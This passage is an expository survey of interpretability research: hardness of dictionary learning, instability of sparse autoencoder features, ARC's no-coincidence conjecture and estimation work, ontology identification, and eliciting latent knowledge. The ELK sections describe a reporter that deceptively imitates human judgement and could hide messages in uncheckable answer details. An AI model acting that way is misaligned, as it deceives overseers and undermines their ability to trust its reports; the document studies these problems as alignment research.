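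Tillmann proved that dictionary learning is NP-hard even when there are only as many directions as dimensions, so the difficulty does not depend on superposition. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, it is also hard to get within a large factor of the sparsest solution. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) gives another proof of NP-hardness, based on a problem about cutting graphs.

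Yet simple methods that alternate between guessing the codes and adjusting the dictionary worked so well on data such as image patches that many practitioners considered the problem solved. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, proved that methods of this kind find the true dictionary in polynomial time if the data meet certain conditions. The main ones, for activations with n dimensions, are:

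- The directions are nearly orthogonal. The overlap between any two is at most μ/√n, for some small number μ.
- Each activation contains at most about √n/(μ log n) features.
- The features occur almost at random. All are about equally common, and no pair occurs together much more or less often than chance would predict.
- When a feature is present, its strength is as likely to be negative as positive, in the sense that it averages zero.
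- The number of directions is at most a constant multiple of n.

The first two conditions limit how much the features interfere with each other. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, no two directions overlap by more than 0.02, and ten features are present with strength 1. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives at least 1 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.82 if the feature is present and at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 if it is absent, so we can tell the two cases apart. With sixty features present, the projection for an absent feature could be as high as 1.2. Randomness matters because features that always occur together could be mistaken for one feature.

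Other algorithms work with many more features per activation. The algorithm in *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) allows nearly as many as there are dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, but takes somewhat longer than polynomial time.

Language models do not seem to meet the conditions for the fast algorithm. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) fitted a dictionary of 16,896 directions to a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 small, with about 36 directions active at a time. With μ = 1, which is close to the theoretical minimum for so many directions, the formula √n/(μ log n) allows only about four active directions. This comparison is rough because the theorem leaves the constant unspecified. The other conditions look doubtful too. Some features are far more common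 than others, and features for French words and French cities, for example, surely occur together more often than chance would predict. Most dictionaries for language models also allow only positive strengths.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them does not make recovery hard. Finding the dictionary is the harder part, and the limits would be much looser if we already knew it. With well-spread directions, sparse coding would then need roughly k log(N/k) dimensions, where N is the number of features and k is how many are present. For the GPT-2 dictionary this is about 220, well below the 768 available.

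### One step instead of a search

Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and sets small or negative values to zero. The resulting list of values is called the code. Its decoder multiplies each value in the code by a direction and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Gradient descent adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping most of the code at zero. A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts the output of one of the larger network's multi-layer perceptrons instead of rebuilding its own input.

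*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding and notes that by mid-2024 researchers were using it on models with billions of parameters. The method is fast because the encoder computes each code in one pass, while classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each activation separately. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the two codes.

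The three-feature example has such a gap. Suppose A has strength 1 and B has strength 3, so the activation is (−0.5, 2.6). Because at most two features can be present, with positive strengths, only this combination produces that activation, and a search would find it. But the reading for A is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so an encoder that uses these readings and drops the negative ones would miss A.

No other weights would fix this. A is present in every activation except those between the directions of B and C, so it should switch on over 240 of the 360 degrees around the origin. But one linear step and a threshold can only switch a feature on for points on one side of a straight line. O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that an encoder of this form always does worse than a search when two or more features can be present at once, there are more features than dimensions, and few enough features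 are present at once for the search to succeed.

The gap may be large in practice. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a model with a million concepts, 100 of them present at once. Ignoring constant factors, recovering those 100 takes about 920 dimensions with a search and about 20,000 with weighted sums. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, adding a threshold to the weighted sums does not help much.

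One defence of simple encoders is that the network's next layer also applies weighted sums and thresholds to its input, so a stronger encoder, like a flexible alignment map, might find features that the network can't use. O'Neill and colleagues think the restriction is too tight, because activations result from many layers of computation. On GPT-2, they compared the standard encoder with one that had an extra hidden layer. They asked a language model to describe each feature and then tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. With the extra layer, the median score rose from about 0.6 to 0.83. The features were easier to describe, but this doesn't show that the network uses them.

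### The dictionary is the harder part

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether a better encoder would be enough to recover features, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They trained on some combinations of features and tested on others. When they searched for each input's code using the true dictionary, the recovered feature strengths had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones, for 50 to 10,000 features. Replacing a sparse autoencoder's encoder with a search while keeping its dictionary barely helped, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong.

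Classical dictionary learning did better than sparse autoencoders on small problems. With 100 features, ten of them present at once in 47 dimensions, its correlation rose to about 0.98 after a thousand training examples, while the autoencoders' correlation stayed lower regardless of the amount of training data. This result is well beyond what the formula above allows with its constant set to 1, so the formula is only a rough guide. But with 10,000 features, the correlation for classical dictionary learning fell to about 0.3.

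That failure probably came from too little data or a poor optimisation method, and better algorithms might help. It would be a mistake to attribute it to NP-hardness, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues held the number of features present fixed while the number of dimensions grew, which makes the theorem's limit on sparsity easier to satisfy.

Nobody knows the true dictionary for real activations, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how accurately the codes could be used to classify texts. For Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, average accuracy was 95.8 percent with classical dictionary learning, 94.6 percent with a sparse autoencoder and 95.6 percent with the raw activations. These differences are small, and the test texts did not include new combinations of concepts, where the failures on artificial data had been largest.

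*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that even an optimal sparse autoencoder generally fails to recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a modified training method that provably recovers all the true features, but only if the activations follow a particular statistical model.

### Different runs find different features

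If a network had a single correct dictionary and the training method found it, two training runs should give the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both closely matched those of a single feature in the other run. The two runs shared 42 percent of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small model, and 30 percent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

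Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The nearest match in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Even with nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

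Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, about 75 percent of the features from one run reappeared in another. Their test compared only decoder directions, and they used a different model and a smaller dictionary, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Deleting stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than deleting even four times as many unstable ones.

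The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement is like the difference between two sets of axes rotated relative to each other, which describe the same space even though none of their directions match. They also built a dictionary from features that many runs shared, and after some further training it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

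Two sparse autoencoders can agree on the dictionary but disagree about which of its features are present in an activation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries this can happen even when the two encoders are equally accurate. In two runs on Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, but only about 23 of the 40 features each run used for an activation typically matched.

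They also prove that two runs must nearly agree if both reconstruct the activations accurately, features occur in varied enough combinations, and the directions that occur together are distinct enough. They require distinctness only for combinations that occur in the data, which makes the condition easy to measure and to encourage during training. Checking every set of 40 directions in a dictionary of 4,096 would take about 10⁹⁶ tests.

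On artificial data, Nelson and colleagues' best model almost always selected the same features in both runs. On Pythia-160M, it reconstructed activations more accurately than the other models, but its features overlapped slightly less between runs than a standard autoencoder's. A simpler change, allowing negative strengths, raised the overlap to about 31 of 40 features. They attribute the remaining disagreement to optimisation. Another possibility is that real activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions. Even their most accurate model left about 15 percent of the activations' squared length unexplained.

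### Larger dictionaries

Enlarging the dictionary reduces reconstruction error, but Paulo and Belrose found that it also reduces agreement between runs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines a related problem that could arise if some features vary along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. For example, a network might arrange the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder could then keep lowering its error by adding directions along that circle, and never find rarer features.

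Scaling up also takes more money and storage, although both requirements grow polynomially. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for models with up to 27 billion parameters, required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that tracing circuits through wide transcoders can take a great deal of computation, and suggests using about 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000.

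### Features that change under paraphrase

A dictionary that is stable between runs could still be a poor guide to what a network is doing. Ladner and Althoff tested whether the most active features stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased. In the mildest test they replaced one word with a synonym from a list, and in the strongest a language model rephrased the whole sentence. They listed the 20 most active features before and after the change, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If ten features are on both lists, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the scores averaged over layers.

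| Model | Autoencoder, one word replaced | Autoencoder, sentence rephrased | Transcoder, one word replaced | Transcoder, sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

These scores come from searching for bad cases, so a more thorough search could find lower ones.

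A safety auditor who relied on such features could be misled. In one example, a sentence asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight most active features for the word "culture" in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. Ladner and Althoff found a nearby activation where all four dropped out of the top eight. However, they found it by searching between the activations of paraphrases, such as one that replaces "someone" with "somebody", so it may not correspond to any actual sentence.

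They also used a verifier to bound how much the original and its replacement can differ in any coordinate, over a whole region of activations. The circuit proofs by Hadad and colleagues similarly limit the difference between an original and its replacement. For an autoencoder with F features on a layer of d dimensions, one check takes time proportional to d²F, or about 14 billion steps for GPT-2. The verifier avoids an exponential search by computing a bound that may be too loose.

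In GPT-2's early layers, the bound was about as large as the changes that paraphrasing causes in the activations. In later layers, both the bound and the errors that Ladner and Althoff found by direct search were larger, so the replacements really are less accurate there.

Training can reduce the problem. When the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 was retrained to keep its error small across whole regions, the certified bound fell by about 90 percent, and the autoencoder used 81 percent fewer features per input, about 14 on average. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20. (With about 14 active features, a list of 20 usually includes some inactive ones, so this test may be a little too strict.) These guarantees cover one layer at a time, and the regions are still too small to combine into a proof about the whole model.

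Ladner and Althoff point out that some of the instability may come from the model. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed in 21 percent of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym, and a faithful dictionary should reflect such changes. Some of the synonyms may also have altered the meaning. Repeating the comparison only on paraphrases that leave the model's predictions almost unchanged would help separate errors in the dictionary from instability in the model.

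## Does every surprising behaviour of a network have an explanation short enough to check?

A network could do something surprising that has no explanation short enough to write down in practice. A better method of searching for explanations would not help in that case.

Mathematicians face a similar question about numbers. They generally believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. If 11 percent of the digits turned out to be 3s, they would expect to find a reason. Timothy Gowers calls this expectation the no-coincidence principle. The reason need not be a proof, as long as it makes the pattern unsurprising.

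The Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit that tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, wanted a version of this idea precise enough to be true or false. In 2025, Eric Neyman set one out in the center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

### A million missing coincidences

A Boolean circuit is reversible if each of its gates turns different inputs into different outputs, so that we can also run the circuit backwards. The conjecture is about reversible circuits that take and return 3n bits. We call it a coincidence when an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

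A random Boolean circuit of this kind should have a great many coincidences. The first 2n bits of the input can take any values, so 2²ⁿ inputs end in n zeros. If the outputs behave like random strings, each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of ending in n zeros too, and we expect 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ coincidences. The chance of having none is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in twenty zeros, and about a million of them should give coincidences. The chance that none do is roughly 1 in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests building random Boolean circuits from n² layers of n gates, where each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so even if we tried them all, luck would probably not produce one with no coincidences.

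Yet some Boolean circuits do have no coincidences. The simplest one flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture says that there is always a reason of some such kind, and that a computer can check it quickly. More exactly, it says that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads a Boolean circuit and an advice string, such that:

- for every Boolean circuit without coincidences, V accepts some advice string of polynomial length
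- for 99 percent of random Boolean circuits, V accepts no advice string at all.

### What the advice has to show

The advice string resembles the short proof of a "yes" answer in NP, except that it does not have to prove that there are no coincidences. It only has to identify structure that could explain their absence and that nearly all random Boolean circuits lack. For the Boolean circuit that flips every bit, the advice could record that each of the last n bits passes through a single NOT gate, and V could confirm this by reading the gates.

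For example, suppose a Boolean circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Changing the first n bits of an input doesn't affect whether it produces a coincidence, so coincidences come in blocks of 2ⁿ. On average there is one block, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37 percent. V must accept the 37 percent of these circuits that have no coincidences, and it may have no quick way to tell them from the rest. It can instead accept every circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged. It will be wrong about most of them, but such circuits are so rare that these errors use up almost none of the 1 percent that the conjecture allows.

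Without that allowance, the conjecture would almost certainly be false. For any logical formula with n variables, we can build a Boolean circuit that reads their values from its first n bits and flips its last n bits unless those values make the formula true. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros only if its first n bits make the formula true. The circuit has no such input exactly when the formula can't be made true, so ruling out such inputs is coNP-hard. If V were never wrong, every problem in coNP would also be in NP, which few theorists believe.

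The centre tried simpler properties first. One was that a Boolean circuit with a single output always gives 1. This isn't surprising, because many natural kinds of random Boolean circuit nearly always compute a constant. V could also do its job without advice, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Reversible Boolean circuits avoid both problems. They can't compute a constant, and random inputs reveal little, since finding one coincidence at n = 100 would take about 10³⁰ tries. The discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes an even earlier version, about counting triangles in random graphs, which turned out to be true for a fairly uninteresting reason.

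### Hidden reasons and missing reasons

In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He suspects that when a system does meet such an unlikely condition, it may usually be for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are networks whose workings no efficient method can determine from the weights.

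However, a short explanation can still be hard to find. Suppose someone takes a simple Boolean circuit whose lack of coincidences has a short explanation, and disguises it. The advice can then consist of the simple circuit, its explanation and the steps of the disguise. V repeats the steps, confirms that they produce the disguised circuit, and checks the explanation. This kind of disguise does not refute the conjecture, which requires only that the advice exist. A counterexample would have to lack coincidences for a reason that nobody could state briefly, even if they knew exactly how the circuit was made.

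A counterexample would also have to look random. The centre's researchers point out that V can accept a Boolean circuit if it has any trace of structure that might explain the missing coincidences. V could start by comparing the proportions of different gates with those in a random Boolean circuit, and accept if they differ too much. The researchers also sampled small Boolean circuits without coincidences and found very obvious structure in them. This is only weak evidence about large circuits, which can have much subtler structure.

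Another objection is that many mathematical facts are arbitrary. A small program may stop after exactly 100 steps, and running it may be the shortest explanation. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the centre, replies that facts like this are not surprising enough to count. It takes ten bits to pick out one of about a thousand programs, and if each has a 1 percent chance of doing something odd, about ten will. The conjecture instead uses a property so improbable that we would not expect any Boolean circuit to have it by chance.

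There appears to be no published proof or refutation of the conjecture, by people or AI systems. If NP equalled coNP, V could be perfect and the conjecture would hold, so an unconditional refutation would prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. That would be a historic result. A refutation that assumed some conjecture from cryptography is a more realistic goal, and would probably persuade most theorists. A proof may be impossible even if the conjecture is true. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it in that case, because they can't rule out that some huge Boolean circuit avoids every coincidence by luck.

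### Raising the 99 percent

The 99 percent figure is somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, if we make one extra assumption and count only random Boolean circuits that have a coincidence, we could replace it with any figure below 100 percent.

A false alarm is a Boolean circuit C that has a coincidence but that V accepts with some advice. The coincidence and the advice together prove that C is a false alarm, so recognising false alarms is in NP. Deciding whether a circuit has a coincidence is NP-complete, so a fast procedure can turn C into another Boolean circuit, C′, that has a coincidence exactly when C is a false alarm.

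The stricter test requires V to accept both C and C′, each with its own advice. If C has no coincidences, it is not a false alarm, so C′ has none either and V accepts both. If C is a false alarm, C′ has a coincidence, and C passes the stricter test only if C′ is a false alarm too. We can then repeat the process with the stricter test in place of V.

The extra assumption is that each round removes at least some fixed share of the remaining false alarms. If that share were half, ten rounds would reduce them from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. The assumption may be wrong, since the procedure that produces C′ could preserve whatever structure caused V's false alarms. The test also becomes impractical. If each round squares the circuit's length, ten rounds multiply the exponent in the running time by about a thousand. Still, the assumption and the original conjecture together imply versions that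 come as close as we like to NP = coNP, which is a reason to be less confident in the original.

### Networks with random weights

Aaronson also describes a version for neural networks. The network takes 2n bits and returns n numbers, and a coincidence is an input for which all n numbers are negative. If each number is negative half the time, independently of the others, a given input is a coincidence with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random network should again have about 2ⁿ coincidences. Aaronson suggests thinking of an all-negative output as a catastrophe. A network without coincidences is then safe on every input, and if the conjecture is true, some short advice distinguishes it from a random network.

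This calculation assumes that a random network gives unrelated outputs for different inputs, and many do not. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which ones do. The answer depends on the activation function, the rule that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. If two inputs have correlation c at one layer of a very wide network, their correlation at the next layer is

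w₀ + w₁c + w₂c² + w₃c³ + …,

where the w's depend on the activation function, are never negative and add up to 1. The first, w₀, is the square of the function's average output divided by the average of its square, when the weighted sums follow a standard bell curve.

The most common activation function, ReLU, passes on only positive sums. Its average output is about 0.40, which makes w₀ about 0.32. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.32 after one step, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, rising towards 1 with further steps. A deep network of this kind gives nearly the same output for every input, so it is not surprising if no input produces an all-negative output. If the activation function's average output is zero and the function is not linear, correlations shrink towards zero instead. This holds for the S-shaped function tanh and for ReLU with 0.40 subtracted from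 its output.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose wide tanh networks as test cases. These networks' outputs are less independent than those of reversible Boolean circuits, because the leftover dependence falls only polynomially with width. The conjecture printed in the paper needs a small correction because it gives the network n input bits instead of 2n. With n bits, we expect only one coincidence per network, and about 37 percent of random networks would have none. V would have to accept all of these, so it could not reject 99 percent of random networks. The version in Aaronson's talk does not have this problem.

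The paper leaves open whether the conjecture is true, but says that if it is false, inscrutable networks could be common. That conclusion seems too strong, since extremely rare exceptions would be enough to refute the conjecture. Refuting it also would not settle whether training would ever produce such an exception.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center turned to a more concrete goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025), which calls it the matching sampling principle. We can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. Under this principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that would let an algorithm estimate that average at least as accurately in the same time by reasoning from the network's structure.

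For example, suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A few million runs are enough to estimate each condition's chance, but observing a single catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

Some facts about a network may have no structural explanation, and the principle allows for this. Suppose a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of its inputs. The explanation might show that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the algorithm could then calculate the percentage by checking all 1,024 settings of those bits. An explanation that only stated the percentage would be useless, so the algorithm must also answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

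Unlike the no-coincidence conjecture, this principle does not require the explanation to be checkable. Suppose a training procedure tries many networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. Someone who watched the training would know that the average is high, but might have no short way to prove it. The centre would let the algorithm trust such a statement without proof. The alternative is to multiply the algorithm's allowed time by the length of the list of weights, which the centre doubts would be feasible in practice.

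The main result so far is for multi-layer perceptrons with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output without running it on any input. The method starts from inputs that follow a bell curve and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each activation and how the activations vary together. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives its average output as about 0.40, without sampling. The method can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

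For a network of width n and fixed depth, the method reaches a typical error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε to be at most about 1/n. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions needed about a thousandth of sampling's arithmetic for two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth for four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The current code is often slower than sampling even when it does less arithmetic.

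The advantage was largest for rare events. In one test, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 percent, using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost always contain no such event.

None of this works yet for trained networks. The method assumes that higher-order departures from a bell curve are small, but training can make particular ones important. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result, which covers the network before training, to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to keep some advice on which departures to track, and to update it after each adjustment of the weights. The centre has also turned the problem into a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with more than $150,000 in funding, according to the blogger jamesrahenry.

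### A digest of the training run

If the explanation has to come from the training run, we might need to store the whole run. Neyman asked whether a short digest would be enough, and Aaronson states the question abstractly. Let x be an n²-bit record of the training data and random choices, and let f(x) be the n-bit trained model. Some properties depend only on the trained model but may be easy to compute only if we also have x. Can we quickly turn x into a digest that is about as long as the model and makes all these properties easy to compute?

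Aaronson offers a possible counterexample from modular arithmetic. Let N be the product of two large primes, and let the "trained model" be the remainder when we divide bˣ by N, for some fixed number b. The properties are the remainders when we divide cˣ by N, where c is another power of b. The trained model determines these remainders, but no one knows a fast way to compute them from it.

Here is how a digest would work with small numbers. Let N = 3 × 11 = 33, b = 2 and x = 1,234,567. The remainders of the powers of 2 after division by 33 repeat every (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20 steps (in fact every 10), so we can replace x with its own remainder after division by 20, which is 7. The trained model is then the remainder of 2⁷ = 128, which is 29. We can use the same digest, 7, for every question of this kind. For example, the remainder of 8ˣ is the remainder of 8⁷, which is 2.

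To compute that digest for a large N, we need to know (p − 1)(q − 1), and anyone who knows it can easily find p and q. Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, and Aaronson sees no other short digest that would work. Without a short digest, if n is 1,000, we would have to keep all million bits of x instead of about 2,000. A quantum computer could factor N and so find the digest. The cryptographer Geoffroy Couteau suggested an example that should withstand quantum computers, but Aaronson objected that it relies on a secret that someone chooses before training and then withholds.

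The example suggests that some procedures have no usable summary, but gradient descent looks nothing like raising a number to a power. The example also does not refute the centre's version of the idea, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as training does. That version covers only averages that we could also estimate by running the trained model, whereas we learn nothing about cˣ by running Aaronson's "model".

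*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes two bets the centre is making. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon (for example, by training a network), and he gives this less than even odds. He also gives the centre about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. When the post appeared, the centre could not yet fully explain even the models in AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks, one of which has 432 parameters.

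## Is it harder to translate a system's concepts into human ones?

Even a short, complete explanation of a network may be useless to someone who wants to know whether a bridge will hold, because the explanation might not mention bridges. A system's ontology is the set of things in its model of the world, such as atoms, people or prices. Ontology identification is the problem of matching these things to human concepts.

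### Making diamond after physics changes

In *Diamond maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define exactly, as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Suppose programmers who know only classical physics build an agent that models the world only as atoms, and tell it to maximise the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others.

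Then the agent finds evidence of protons, neutrons and quantum effects, which none of its models include. According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a wiki article on the example, the model that fits best is a universe of old-fashioned atoms containing a vast computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulation. A person would redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons, but the article offers no general rule for making such changes.

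The obstacle here is that the programmers tied the goal to a model that turned out to be wrong. The example gives the agent as much computing time as it needs. One commenter on the article objects that nobody would specify a real goal this way, and that an agent that had learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. That is a fair reply, but it moves the difficulty to learning what "diamond" refers to.

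In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) proposed a way to carry an agent's goal over to a new model in which the goal may have no clear meaning, a situation he calls an ontological crisis. His method maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the old model's states, then assigns the new state their average value, weighted by those probabilities.

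In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, but discovers five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The method looks for a map from the new cells to the old ones and another map back, so that each model can predict the effects of a step in the other. This resembles causal abstraction, but in both directions. De Blanc's program improved the maps by small adjustments and got stuck on several different answers. In the best of ten runs, the new middle cell was split about evenly between the two old middle cells, and each end matched the corresponding end, so the agent would still walk to the right end.

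The two maps contain 40 numbers. If each model had thirty binary variables instead, the maps would contain about 2 × 10¹⁸, and de Blanc acknowledges that the method is "not computationally tractable for large ontologies". The maps grow this large because the method lists every state, which another method might avoid.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose video looks good to people. Some videos look good only because a robber has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the system predicts such a video because of the robber's trick, its internal state must reflect the trick somehow. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report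 facts like this. Christiano and colleagues would train a second component, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can label training examples only when they are sure what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels:

- A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's state. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The translator looks through the points and picks the right description.
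- A human simulator reads only the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from it.

The two disagree only when the video would fool people, and those cases never appear in the training data. The human simulator passes because it computes the answer itself instead of finding it in the predictor, which is much the same reason that flexible alignment maps passed on untrained networks.

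So far the problem is an underspecified goal, which more computation would not fix. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training based only on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee honesty if the evaluators would make mistakes in some situation outside training, even if all their feedback during training is correct. If they make mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every optimal agent will imitate the evaluators instead of answering honestly. The proof assumes that agents make the best possible use of their models, so it ignores limits on computation. It also assumes that people and the agent share the same variables, so honesty can fail even when there is nothing to translate. The theorem doesn't cover training methods that favour some capable agents over others based on their internal workings.

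To get better labels, we could use AI assistants to teach people whatever the predictor has learned, so that they could judge harder cases. But gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than anything resembling science would need. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take far less computation than training one that can also explain why. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, and teaching people this way might not qualify.

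### Making translation the cheaper option

Since the labels can't separate the two reporters, many proposals add a penalty meant to favour the direct translator. Even if translation is not hard in absolute terms, this approach can fail if translating incurs a larger penalty than imitating a person.

**Penalising complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, while a translator needs only a definition for each concept. But the definitions may be longer than the model. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. In their example, people see only the number of live cells in each large block. They know that one kind of object moves diagonally at a steady speed, a rule that stays short however large the object is. A translator has to store the object's exact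 pattern of cells, which takes few bits for five cells but could take a million bits for an irregular pattern of a million cells.

**Penalising running time** might favour the translator, because the human simulator has to work out what happened from the video, while the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. However, if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even looking up the relevant ones may take longer than simulating a person. The counterexample is weaker here because the simulator's task can be hard too. Inference is NP-hard in general for the kind of probabilistic model that Christiano and colleagues assume, and they leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could make simulation slower than translation.

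A hardness result would help here, but the actual training questions would have to be hard to answer from the video and easy to answer from the predictor's state. Worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee that. Someone would also have to know the right answers, perhaps because they had planned the break-in. A question about a coded message in the video wouldn't qualify, because the predictor can't decipher the message either.

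An auditor could try to distinguish a translator from a human simulator by checking its answers against each other. Suppose a harmless-looking action gives a robber a 49 percent chance of tampering with the camera, and the vault independently has a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. A translator would report tampering in 49 percent of cases and a successful defence in 1 percent, with no correlation between the two. If people think both events are equally unlikely, a human simulator would split the safe-looking cases evenly, reporting each event about 25 percent of the time and almost never both together. Independent events that common would coincide in about 6 percent of cases, so an auditor could notice that the two reports almost never coincide.

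To hide the pattern, the simulator would need to know where people's expectations are wrong. Learning this from the predictor could take as much computation as translating. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the simulator might learn it from a model only twice as large as the human model, even if the predictor is a trillion times as large. They consider this counterexample far from conclusive.

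**Rewarding usefulness.** In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals, which it reviewed in *ELK prize results*. One common idea was to reward a reporter if its answers help another AI system with a separate task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A human simulator should do badly, because it ignores everything in that state except the video. But it could pass on extra information through the wording of its answers. Even if we allow only short, mutually consistent answers, it could encode information in details people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Inventing a consistent world that also carries a message may take too much computation, so the centre treats this counterexample as an additional pessimistic assumption.

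The table gives several other proposals, with a case in which each could favour the wrong reporter.

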